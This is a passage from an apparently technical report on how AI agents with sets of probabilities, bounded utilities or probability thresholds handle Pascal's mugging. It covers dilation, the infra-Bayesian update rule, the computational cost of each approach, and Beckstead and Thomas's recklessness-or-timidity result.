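p(heads, given that it is incorrect) = 1 − p(X)

A function that assigned X probability 1 now assigns heads probability 1, and one that assigned X probability 0 now assigns heads probability 0. The probability of heads was exactly 1/2 but now ranges from 0 to 1, and it would have had the same range whichever side came up. This widening is called dilation.

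Suppose a Gamma-maximin agent can take a bet that wins 10 units on heads and loses 5 on tails:

| When it decides | Probability of heads | Worst expected value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 1/2 | 2.5 | accepts |
| After "correct" | 0 to 1 | −5 | refuses |
| After "incorrect" | 0 to 1 | −5 | refuses |

The agent knows by backward induction that it will refuse the bet if it hears the answer, so it would pay up to 2.5 units not to hear it. An adversary could make money by threatening to reveal the answer.

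White thinks the agent's beliefs are at fault, because an agent that knows its probability for heads will soon range from 0 to 1, whatever it learns, should already have that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each probability function in the agent's set does match the average of its own later values. The two possible answers also leave the agent with different sets of functions, even though the range for heads is the same in both. The answer is relevant to the coin, despite appearances, under every function except those that give X a probability of exactly 1/2.

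This is a fair defence of the beliefs, but it doesn't help the agent that has just paid 2 units to stay ignorant.

### Is the decision rule at fault?

Bradley and Steele explain the payment by treating the credal set as a committee with one member for each probability function. The member who is certain of X would welcome the answer if it could make the later choice alone. It would take the bet after "correct" and refuse it after "incorrect", for an expected gain of 5 units. The member who is certain that X is false would make the opposite choices and also expect to gain 5 units. But the committee chooses by Gamma-maximin and will refuse the bet after either answer, so every member expects to gain nothing from learning the answer, and all agree to pay.

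Seidenfeld blames the decision rule rather than the use of sets of probabilities. His 1988 argument, which Bradley and Steele set out, applies to any rule that ranks all options but reverses preferences as thresholds did in the independence money pump. If an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a 5% chance of B to a 5% chance of A, it will pay a little to commit itself to B before it learns whether the 5% event has happened.

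Maximality instead gives up the complete ranking of options, and does somewhat better. It permits both accepting and refusing the bet after either answer, so the agent cannot predict its own choice. Under the probability function that assigns X probability 1, learning the answer could be worth 5, 2.5, 0 or −2.5 units, depending on what the agent does after each answer. Paying 2 units to stay ignorant and then betting is worth 0.5. Bradley and Steele count an option as worse under a function only if its highest possible value is below the other's lowest. Since 0.5 lies between −2.5 and 5, the agent may either learn the answer or pay to stay ignorant.

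Maximality always permits an agent to learn free evidence. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the permitted acts include the one with the highest expected utility under any given probability function in the agent's set, once that function is updated. The possible values of learning therefore include the value it would have if the agent always chose by that function, and by Good's theorem this is at least as high as the value of not learning. The same holds for E-admissibility. Both rules sometimes permit the agent to pay to avoid free evidence, but they never require it, and Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise agents can do better.

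Their proof does not protect an agent that adds the status-quo default, which did well against money pumps. Whichever answer this agent hears, betting is no longer better under every function, so it sticks with not betting. Learning the answer is then worth 0 under every function, while giving up 2 units to bet without hearing it is worth 0.5, so the agent has to give up the 2 units. It can avoid this only if it can take the bet before hearing the answer, because the bet is then the status quo.

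### An irrelevant detail can make the agent pay

Dilation can also make a Gamma-maximin agent give in to a mugger it had decided to resist. Suppose the agent is sure that exactly one in 10^15 threats of a certain kind is real. A mugger threatens to destroy 10^15 units unless the agent gives him 5. The expected loss from refusing is 1 unit, so the agent plans to refuse.

It then notices that the mugger wears a badge with a three-digit number. Among liars, all 1,000 numbers are equally common, but the agent has no idea which numbers people who make real threats wear. Under one function in its set, everyone who makes a real threat wears this number, which makes the threat 1,000 times as likely. The upper probability is now 10^-12, so the worst expected value of refusing is −1,000 and the agent hands over the 5 units.

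Any other number would have had the same effect, so before looking, the agent would pay up to 4 units to have the badge covered. With maximality and the status-quo default, it would still refuse, because under other probability functions in its set, nobody who makes a real threat wears that number.

### Belief inertia

Evidence can also fail to move the end of a range, as with the Gamma-maximin agent whose lower probability stayed at zero after evidence of 10^15 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. It doesn't make the agent break its plan, which is to refuse whatever the mugger does.

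Excluding zero does not cure inertia, and Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that a stronger restriction also fails. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. Every function in the set must start with a probability of heads between 10% and 90%, and must give every range of biases some probability. One function that meets both conditions updates as if 900,000 heads and 100,000 tails had already been observed. After 1,000 real tosses with 500 heads, its probability for heads on the next toss is still 89.96%. Other functions change just as little from every starting value in between, so the set still covers everything from 10% to 90%.

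Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails, but that doesn't work by itself, since the stubborn function above satisfies a limit of nine to one. The designer has to limit the number of imaginary tosses. If no function may start with more than ten, the range after the 1,000 real tosses runs only from about 49.5% to 50.5%.

Such a limit has to come from something other than the evidence. The philosopher J. M. Joyce argues that a set should contain every function compatible with the evidence, and he accepts that an agent with no evidence about a coin cannot learn from tosses. Vallinder replies that Joyce's principle spreads the problem to almost every belief. An agent that starts with no evidence must include nearly every function, so its range for any claim that could be either true or false is as wide as possible. To avoid this, the agent must start with a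 smaller set. The choice of that set is partly subjective, but the reason for using a set was to avoid going beyond the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* treats this as a dilemma for those who think that beliefs should reflect only evidence.

A designer may accept a subjective starting set. The other solution, dropping probability functions that gave the evidence a very low probability, makes the agent break its plans. Suppose the agent's probabilities that the mugger is honest range from 0 to 10^-12. The mugger may perform a feat that is certain if he is honest and has a 10^-15 chance if he is lying. The Gamma-maximin agent plans to refuse even after the feat, because paying can only lose under the function that gives honesty a probability of zero.

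The function that gave honesty a probability of 10^-12 also gave the feat about 1,000 times the probability that the function at zero did. If the agent sees the feat and drops every function that gave it less than 5% of the highest probability any function gave it, the agent's lower probability for honesty jumps from 0 to about 98%, and it pays the mugger. Most people would probably want the agent to change its mind here, so keeping to a plan is not always desirable.

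### Changing the game or changing the set

An agent that follows Gamma-maximin, choosing the option with the best worst-case expected utility, can abandon its plan when it learns something new. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern's *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2011), an agent must predict whether a variable is 0 or 1, knowing that it is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it will see a signal whose connection with the variable is completely unknown. Its best worst-case plan is to ignore the signal and predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. But once it has seen the signal and updated every probability function in its set, it prefers to predict by tossing a fair coin, which is wrong half the time.

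They explain the change by imagining an opponent who picks a probability function from the set. If he must pick before the signal appears, the original plan remains best after the agent sees the signal. If he can wait until he has seen the signal, the agent is right to choose again. On this view the change is not a real inconsistency, because the agent is playing a different game in each case. In White's puzzle, X is true or false before the toss and nobody can alter it afterwards, so the agent should accept the bet whatever it hears. Hill (2020) likewise argues that standard treatments misstate dynamic consistency, and that a better formulation removes its conflict with decision rules other than expected utility.

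Another repair is to enlarge the set until both games have the same answer. Epstein and Schneider (2003) call the required property rectangularity. A set is rectangular if, whenever the agent takes the probabilities of the signals from one function in the set and the probabilities given each signal from any others, the combined function is also in the set. Grünwald and Halpern prove that with a rectangular set, any choice that is best in the worst case after the signal was also best before it. If every function also gives every signal a positive probability, the reverse is true too.

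In the painted coin example, each answer has a probability of 1/2, and after either one heads can have any probability from 0 to 1. A rectangular set must therefore include a probability function under which tails is certain after both answers. Under that function tails was certain from the start, so the agent no longer treats the coin as fair. It stays consistent by refusing the bet both before and after the answer, but it gives up a bet worth 2.5 units.

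In the badge example, the mugging succeeds if the agent uses the rectangular set. That set includes a probability function that gives the threat a probability of 10^-12 whatever the number is. Before it sees the badge, the agent now plans to pay, and it sticks to that plan.

Also, a set that is rectangular for one series of observations may not be for another, so the designer has to know in advance which signals the agent will receive and in what order.

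### The infra-Bayesian update rule

Infra-Bayesianism is a framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel for agents that cannot model their surroundings exactly. It keeps the original set but changes how the agent updates. In an interview with the podcast host Filan, Kosoy explains why the usual method makes agents abandon their plans. The plan with the best worst case is often a hedge, which avoids doing too badly in any branch of the future. The usual method updates each function separately, which discards the branches that didn't happen and so removes the reason for the hedge.

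The infra-Bayesian rule keeps a record of those branches. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes each member of the set as a probability function p with a scale factor λ and an offset b, which values a plan at

λ × (expected utility under p) + b

When the agent observes E, it updates each member as follows:

1. It keeps only the part of p in which E is true, without scaling it back up to a total of 1. The member therefore counts for less if it gave E a low probability.
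2. It adds to b the expected utility, weighted by λ, that its plan would have earned in the branches where E is false.

The agent then shifts and rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. If the set contains only one function, the result is the same as Bayes' rule.

For the painted coin, the best plan is to accept the bet after either answer. Suppose the agent hears "correct". Before the final rescaling, three members of its set value its options like this:

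| Probability of X | Offset from "incorrect" | Value of accepting | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The worst value is 2.5 for accepting and −2.5 for refusing, so the agent accepts as planned and has no reason to pay to stay ignorant. (The paper doesn't allow negative offsets, but adding 5 to every payoff removes them without changing the choice.) The agent that sees the badge also keeps to its plan. Refusing has a worst value of −1 across all 1,000 numbers, while paying on this number alone has a worst value of −1.005, because the real threat might come with a different number.

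This protection requires the agent to keep track of what it would have done and gained in situations that never arose. The paper also assumes bounded returns, so its rule supplements a bound on utility rather than replacing it.

Some people will also dislike what the rule recommends in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Planning to pay is worth $499,950 on average, so an infra-Bayesian agent hands over the $100 even after seeing the coin land heads. Kosoy counts this as a success. The agent gives nothing to a stranger who merely claims to have tossed such a coin if its lower probability for the story is zero, because refusing was then the best plan from the start.

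For the same reason, the rule does not fix belief inertia. An agent that planned to refuse the mugger whatever he did will still refuse even if he performs a miracle.

Kosoy also mentions that the method can fail if what happens now depends on what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero.

### When evidence crosses the threshold

An agent that ignores small probabilities can reverse its plans even though it has only one probability function. Suppose its threshold is 10^-9, and the mugger in the example offer is certain to perform some feat if he is honest and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of performing it if he is lying. Beforehand, the agent ignores the 10^-12 chance that it will see the feat and then receive the prize, so it plans to refuse even if the feat occurs. But the feat raises the probability that he is honest to about 10^-8, which is above the threshold, so the agent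 now values the promise at 10 million units and pays.

The agent foresees a 1 in 10,000 chance of wasting 5 units, so it would give up as much as 0.0005 units to avoid watching. The amounts can be much larger. Suppose an object in space has a 10^-10 chance of hitting the Earth and destroying 10^15 units. Deflecting it takes 5 units now or 50,000 later. A telescope will soon show either that the object will certainly miss (a 99% chance) or that its probability of impact is 10^-8 (a 1% chance).

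An expected-utility maximiser deflects the object at once, because the expected loss is 100,000 units. The agent with the threshold ignores the risk of impact but takes its own future behaviour into account. It knows there is a 1% chance that bad news from the telescope will make it spend 50,000 units, which is an expected expense of 500 units. Deflecting the object now for 5 units would avoid this expense, but if the agent can cover the telescope's lens for 1 unit, it will do that instead. Seidenfeld's argument predicts this aversion to information.

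A resolute agent would leave the telescope alone, but it would also do nothing after the bad news. It would refuse the mugger even if his feats made his honesty practically certain, because when it made its plan, the chance that he was honest and would perform them was at most 10^-12. Resolute choice therefore gives an agent with a probability threshold a form of inertia, in its actions instead of its beliefs.

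## How hard is each approach to compute?

An agent has to do three kinds of computation: evaluate a single choice, plan over many steps, and learn from data how its surroundings behave. For an expected-utility maximiser, evaluating a choice with 1,000 possible outcomes takes 1,000 multiplications and a sum. For planning, researchers often model the world as a Markov decision process, in which the agent moves between a finite number of states and the odds of each move depend only on its current state and action. Dynamic programming can then work out the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it.

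Planners usually give later rewards less weight, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the computation most algorithms need grows with 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it roughly tenfold.

### What a bound adds

Capping a reward takes only one comparison per outcome. In planning, the amount of computation depends on what the designer caps. If the reward at each step is capped at 10^6 units, dynamic programming works as before. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted total then cannot exceed 10^8 units. A 10^-12 chance of that is worth 0.0001 units, so the agent refuses the example offer. Without discounting, the mugger can promise a million units a day for a billion days, and the cap no longer protects the agent.

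Applying a function like Bx/(B + |x|) to the running total takes more computation, because the agent's choices then depend on how much it already has and the planner must treat the total as part of the state. A problem with 1,000 states and a million possible totals becomes one with a billion states. The exponential function avoids this, but it has no lower bound.

Many planners don't add up every outcome. They simulate random futures and average the results, and the error depends on the range R between the best and worst utilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, an estimate is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is

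n = R² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating expected utility to within 1 unit with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 samples if utilities span a range of 200 units, and 7.4 trillion if they span 2 million. If utility is unbounded, no number of samples guarantees this accuracy.

A bound on utility also limits the error from ignoring some possibilities. If their total probability is p and utility has a range of R, ignoring them changes an option's expected utility by at most p × R. With a range of 2 million units, ignoring possibilities with a total probability of 10^-9 changes it by at most 0.002 units. De Blanc's theorems rule out any such shortcut for an agent that has unbounded utility and considers every computable world.

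### Sampling is not a probability threshold

A planner that samples already misses most rare events, which makes it look as if it had a probability threshold. Suppose it simulates a million futures for each decision, drawing each with its true probability:

| Probability of the prize | Chance that a million samples include it | Agent with a threshold of 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 99.995% | counts it |
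| 10^-6 | 63% | counts it |
| 10^-9 | 0.1% | counts it |
| 10^-12 | 0.0001% | ignores it |

Whether the sampling planner ignores a rare event depends on chance. In the example offer, the prize appears in the planner's samples in about one decision in a million. When it does, it appears in one of the million sampled futures, so the planner estimates its probability as 10^-6, values the promise at a billion units instead of 1,000, and would pay up to that amount. In nearly every other decision, the planner values the promise at zero and refuses. The average value over many decisions is still 1,000 units.

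More computing power also makes this planner easier to mug, because it can draw more samples. With a trillion samples per decision, the prize appears at least once in 63% of decisions. A probability threshold set at 10^-9 does not change with computing power.

Sampling misses ordinary dangers too. A run of a million samples has only about a 10% chance of including a one-in-10-million event, although an agent that ignores only probabilities below 10^-9 would take that event into account. Engineers handle this with importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they happen and gives each one less weight. But this can make the agent vulnerable to the mugging again. If the planner simulates an honest mugger in half its futures and gives each of those a weight of 2 × 10^-12, it values the promise at about 1,000 units and pays the mugger.

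Applying a realistic probability threshold by sampling takes a lot of computation. An agent needs about 3 billion samples for a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability 10^-9 at least once, and about 100 billion to estimate that probability to within roughly 10%. In practice, it has to calculate such probabilities from a model.

The designer must also specify how the program groups outcomes. If it groups them by utility, as Kosonen suggests, the agent has to add up the probabilities of all the histories that lead to each level of utility. Thirty coin tosses have about a billion possible histories. If utility depends only on the number of heads, a formula gives the 31 totals directly, but computer scientists know no fast method that works for every model.

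Tail discounting, which cuts off the best and worst outcomes, is easy to apply to samples when the threshold is high. With a million sampled futures and a threshold of 1%, the agent discards the best 10,000 and the worst 10,000. With a threshold of 10^-9, it would need a billion samples to discard even one from each end.

Probability discounting also makes planning harder, because it violates the independence axiom, on which dynamic programming relies. A resolute agent may therefore have to compare whole plans. With five decisions, two actions at each and two possible observations after each, dynamic programming requires at most 341 choices between two actions, but there are 2^31 complete plans, about 2.1 billion. An agent that uses backward induction avoids this search, but is then vulnerable to the money pumps described earlier.

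### Measuring the agent's influence

A leverage penalty is easy to compute when the mugger says how many people are at stake, since the agent only has to divide the claim's prior probability by that number. Applying the penalty to every hypothesis is much harder. Yudkowsky's combined prior, (2^-K)/V, requires the number V of people the agent could affect in each possible world and the length K of the shortest program for that world, which no program can compute in general.

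No program can compute V in general either. Suppose a machine is running some program, and the agent will gain the power to help 10^15 people if the program ever stops. To know V, the agent must know whether the program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. Yudkowsky's and Gwern's essays give formulas for the penalty but no algorithm for measuring influence.

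In a small model, the agent could measure its influence by planning. For each hypothesis, it would work out the best and worst results it could bring about and take the difference. With 1,000 hypotheses, it would have to solve 2,000 planning problems before it had a prior.

An error in V matters less if the agent uses the same estimate for both the probability and the utility, because the estimate cancels and the expected gain is still k. The error is more dangerous if the agent sets the prior first and discovers the stakes later. Suppose k is 1 and the agent initially thinks a hypothesis would let it affect 10^6 units, so it assigns a probability of 10^-6. If it then realises that the stakes are 10^15 units but keeps the old probability, it expects to gain a billion. The physics colleague in Yudkowsky's story could cause this mistake, because it takes some thought to see that the dark-energy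 equations imply a googolplex of future people.

The leverage penalty doesn't make sampling reliable either, because it limits the expected gain but not the range of outcomes. A 10^-15 chance of 10^15 units has an expected value of 1 unit and a variance of about 10^15. An agent would need about 10^15 samples to reduce the typical error of its estimate to 1 unit.

### Finding the worst case for one choice

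Evaluating a choice with Gamma-maximin requires the extra step of finding its minimum expected utility over the credal set. This is trivial for the example offer, because the worst case is always at one end of the range.

With more outcomes, a designer can describe the set by constraints, such as that rain is at least twice as likely as snow. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance*, write the calculation as a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently:

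minimise Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome), subject to the constraints on p

Gamma-maximin needs one linear program per option. Maximality compares options in pairs, so k options can require k(k − 1) programs, according to *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019). With 100 options, Gamma-maximin needs 100 programs and maximality needs up to 9,900. E-admissibility also needs 100, but each is more complex. An agent that keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability function needs only 99 programs to find out which alternatives qualify.

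Nakharutai and colleagues sped up Gamma-maximin by giving the solver a good starting point and stopping early once the answer was clear. Their methods beat the standard ones in simulations unless the constraints far outnumbered the options and outcomes.

Linear programs become impractical when the outcomes are combinations of many uncertain facts, since 50 yes-or-no facts have about 10^15 combinations. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a programming language that handles such problems more compactly. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to cross a road, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program checks the four combinations of extreme values and calculates that the robot's probability of crossing is between 0.36 and 0.81.

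With k unknown probabilities, the exact method checks 2^k combinations, so 50 unknowns would again mean about 10^15. The language offers two shortcuts. One searches for the worst case by gradient descent but may miss it. The other calculates with whole intervals in a single pass, giving limits that are sure to contain the true value but may be too wide.

Some problems of this kind are NP-hard, so they probably have no fast exact solution. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Inference is harder still in general for credal networks, which link many variables and give each a set of probabilities. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) places it in a class called NP^PP,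 where even checking a proposed worst case can mean adding up an enormous number of possibilities. Inference is fast, however, when the variables are yes-or-no and linked without loops. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) finds that in networks with loops, limiting every variable to yes-or-no makes updating on evidence no easier.

*Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) shows how to do many of these calculations efficiently by assuming a weaker form of independence between variables. The resulting ranges can be wider, though, and wider ranges make a Gamma-maximin agent more likely to give in to threats.

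### Planning against the worst case

A robust Markov decision process gives the agent a set of possible probabilities for its moves. Grand-Clément shows that even calculating the worst case for one fixed plan can be NP-hard. Suppose the states are towns and the possible moves are roads. The agent has no decisions to make and gains 1 unit whenever it is in its home town. An imaginary opponent sets the probabilities to keep the agent away from home for as long as possible, but the probabilities of the moves into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the moves out of it. The opponent does best if some route visits every town exactly once before returning home, so calculating the worst case would also show whether such a route exists. Deciding whether one exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

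*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that even approximating the worst case is NP-hard without assumptions about the uncertainty set.

The problem becomes manageable if the opponent can set the odds in each state independently of the others. This is a version of rectangularity, the property that made Gamma-maximin agents follow their plans in the previous section. Finding the worst case is then an ordinary planning problem for the opponent. If the set of allowed odds is also closed and convex, a modified dynamic programming method finds the agent's best plan. Grand-Clément presents results showing that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest assumption that makes dynamic programming work.

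This result is awkward for a designer because rectangularity also made the agent pay the mugger with the numbered badge. Under the infra-Bayesian update rule, the agent refused to pay him because it kept the original set. But that set may not be rectangular, so the agent is back to the hard problem of finding the best plan without being able to rely on rectangularity.

Rectangularity does not make every decision rule easy to compute. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a rule like Duncan's, which minimises the most the agent could lose by choosing wrongly, is NP-hard to apply even when the opponent can set the odds independently for every state and action.

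### Learning against an opponent

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows its credal set. Researchers use bandit problems to study how it could learn one. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes the outcome. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns every arm a set of probability functions. An opponent picks a function from the true hypothesis's set in every round, and can take the agent's past choices into account.

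Regret measures how much the agent loses by not knowing the true hypothesis:

regret = T × V* − expected total reward over T rounds

V* is the reward per round that the best arm guarantees against any opponent the true hypothesis allows. If regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. It falls to a tenth when T rises a hundredfold.

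*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves bounds of this kind for a broad class of problems. Its learner works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money when the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions contradict it. A pessimistic bettor makes money when the market's predicted rewards are too high. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore keep winning forever, which limits the predictions' total error.

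Appel and Kosoy's learner for robust Markov decision processes is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one exists. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, their bound on its regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this is about 450√T, so it would take about 20 million episodes to bring the bound on average loss below 0.1, with rewards scaled so that the agent can be sure of no more than about 1 per episode. A thousandfold increase in T multiplies this bound by about 32, compared with 100 for the earlier bound, which grew with T^(2/3).

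In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient learner for one special case. The arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the chosen arm to the average outcome. The learner keeps a region, shaped like a stretched ball, of the combinations of arm and outcome that its experience supports. It then repeats these steps:

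1. It picks the arm with the best worst-case reward, giving less weight to bad outcomes far outside the region.
2. It plays that arm until the average outcome has strayed too far from the region.
3. It enlarges the region to take in what it has seen.

Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the region's size, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T. The learner's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, and its regret is of order √T. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a regret bound of order T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then improved to the current one.

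Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the ball of outcomes is replaced with a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list), or if the ball of arms is replaced with a shape that has flat sides, such as a cube. It also happens if the coefficients of the outcomes in the equations can depend on the arm. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the hypothesis is known. In the simplex case, for instance, computing the value of the best arm would also solve the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a family of problems in which planning is easy but learning is hard.

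These results matter less for a simple mugging. With only a few options, such as paying and refusing, the Exp3 algorithm learns efficiently, with regret of order √T. The hardness comes from choices with many interacting parts, like dividing a budget among hundreds of projects.

### The trap experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a working learner, tested in May 2026 on problems with a small number of outcomes and no changing state. To save computation, the agent stores only the corner points of its set, and the infra-Bayesian update never adds new ones. When the set had a single member, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one in four test problems.

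In the main experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. Risky worlds differed from safe ones only in that the arm with the more frequent reward also occasionally lost the agent 1,000 units. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worse of the two types of world.

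| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the arm that looked best at the time. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis, reduced the median regret of the badly mistaken agent only from 609.6 to 595.2.

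The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds, with a 1% chance of the trap going off at each pull. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent typically spent 99 of the 100 rounds on the worse arm in safe worlds, because it could never rule out a trap. A Gamma-maximin agent gives in to a mugger's threat for the same reason.

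The experiment provides little evidence about tiny probabilities, since any of the agents in earlier sections would take a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units seriously. The paper also notes that regret in the experiment still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, rather than to √T as it does for the theoretical learners.

### Why credal learners need bounded rewards

All these learning results assume a bounded range of rewards. Appel and Kosoy scale rewards to between 0 and 1, the infra-Bayesian agent uses a bounded return function, and Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound grows with the range. Without a limit, an arm could carry a one-in-10-million chance of losing 10^15 units on each pull. That arm would lose 100 million units per pull on average, yet an agent would have about a 90% chance of pulling it a million times without seeing that loss.

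Kosoy and Pathak also require the limit on the range to be written as a tally, with one mark per unit, instead of in digits. Writing 10^15 takes 16 digits but a quadrillion marks. Since they measure efficiency against the length of the input, their learner counts as efficient even if its running time grows in proportion to the range.

To see how much the range matters, suppose that regret is simply the range multiplied by √T, and that the agent makes 1,000 decisions a second. With a range of 10^15 units, the agent would need 4 × 10^28 rounds, or about a billion billion years, to reduce its average loss to 5 units, the amount given up in the example offer. If utility is bounded between −10^6 and 10^6, the agent would need about five years.

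The credal approach therefore depends on a bound on utility, and a bound low enough for practical learning may by itself lead an agent to refuse many muggers. On the same assumptions, an agent that has to learn within a century can have a bound of at most about 4.4 million units. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser with that bound, starting from zero utility, would refuse any promise it thought had less than about a one in a million chance of being kept. A matching lower bound would also stop a Gamma-maximin agent from giving in to the threat that made it pay earlier, since a 10^-12 chance of losing 4.4 million units is an expected loss of far less than 5.

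## How well can designers predict what the agent will do?

Beckstead and Thomas prove a result that tells designers what kinds of strange choices to expect, though not when the agent will make them. Any rule for choosing between gambles has at least one of these features:

- Recklessness: the agent gives up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- Timidity: the agent sometimes passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny fall in probability.
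- Non-transitivity: the agent prefers A to B and B to C, but does not prefer A to C.

The proof takes an agent that is not timid and leads it down a chain of offers:

1. The agent starts with a sure payoff.
2. Because it is not timid, there is some larger payoff that it prefers, even though the chance of getting it is 0.1% lower.
3. For the same reason, there is a still larger payoff that it prefers to that one, at a chance 0.1% lower again. The chain can continue for as long as anyone likes.
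4. After 27,618 steps the chance is below 10^-12, the probability in the example offer.
5. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it prefers the last gamble to the sure payoff it started with, so it is reckless.

The 0.1% figure is only an example, and the argument works for any standard of what counts as a tiny fall. A matching proof covers harms, so the same choice arises for threats.

The proof requires no assumptions about utilities, so it applies to all the agents in this report. An expected-utility maximiser is reckless if its utility is unbounded above and timid if it is bounded above. Ignoring small probabilities makes an agent timid near the threshold, and some versions of this rule also make its preferences cyclic. An agent with unbounded utility and a leverage penalty or a credal set is still reckless whenever it is sure of the odds.

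Ordinary caution about risk does not prevent Pascal's mugging. Beckstead and Thomas consider agents that shrink the probability of a good outcome before multiplying it by the utility. An agent that squares the probability would value the example offer at 10^-24 × 10^15 = 10^-9 units and refuse it, but at the same probability it would accept any offer that promised more than 5 × 10^24 units.

### The devil's 50,000 deals

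The agents end up with very different deals when the devil makes his offers. Deal n gives 10^n years of happy life with probability 0.999^n, and each agent starts with deal 0, a guaranteed year.

| Agent | Last deal it takes | Chance of getting the years |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded utility | 50,000 | below 10^-21 |
| Bx/(B + x), B = 10^6 years | 9 | 99.1% |
| Bx/(B + x), B = 10^9 years | 12 | 98.8% |
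| Threshold of 10^-9 | 20,712 | about 10^-9 |
| Threshold of 10^-6 | 13,808 | about 10^-6 |
| Leverage penalty, k = 1,000, only the devil's word for it | 3 | 99.7% |
| Leverage penalty, odds known | 50,000 | below 10^-21 |
| Credal set, odds known | 50,000 | below 10^-21 |

The thresholds stop the mugger in the example offer, yet they leave the agent close to reckless, since it almost certainly dies that night.

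Under the leverage penalty, the agent's choice depends on its evidence. If it has only the devil's word, it divides the probability it assigns to any prize above 1,000 years by the size of the prize. It then refuses every deal after deal 3, because each further swap would lower its expected number of years by 0.1%. If it has enough evidence to be sure of the odds, the penalty no longer matters and it takes every deal.

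The bounded agent's refusal of deal 10 protects an almost certain billion years, so it may be prudent. Beckstead and Thomas reply that timid agents also refuse when they have much less to protect. Suppose the agent with B = 10^6 years has a 10% chance of 10 billion years. Someone repeatedly offers to multiply the prize by ten, except that in one winning case out of a hundred, the same one each time, it shrinks by 10 million years instead. The agent accepts five times and refuses the sixth offer. That offer would give it a 9.9% chance of getting 10^16 years instead of 10^15, but the agent refuses because of a 0.1% chance of getting 9.94 billion years instead of 9.95 billion.

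### Tests that mislead

Designers often test a system on small problems before they trust it with large ones, but these tests can mislead them when the agent's utility is bounded. If B is 10^6 days, the agent prefers an even chance of 3 days to a guaranteed 1 day. If both prizes are a million times larger, it prefers the guaranteed prize, which has a utility of 500,000, compared with an expected utility of 375,000 for the gamble.

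Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that an agent's ranking of two gambles should not change when all the stakes grow by the same factor. The paper shows that an agent with transitive preferences can keep this property and avoid recklessness only by being extremely sensitive to probability. Suppose the agent won't give up some sure good for a 10^-12 chance of anything:

- If it would give up a smaller good for that chance, then multiplying the stakes until the smaller good equals the larger one reverses its choice.
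- If it would give up nothing at all, then somewhere between 10^-12 and 1 there are two almost equal probabilities such that the agent never prefers any prize at the lower one to a trifle at the higher one.

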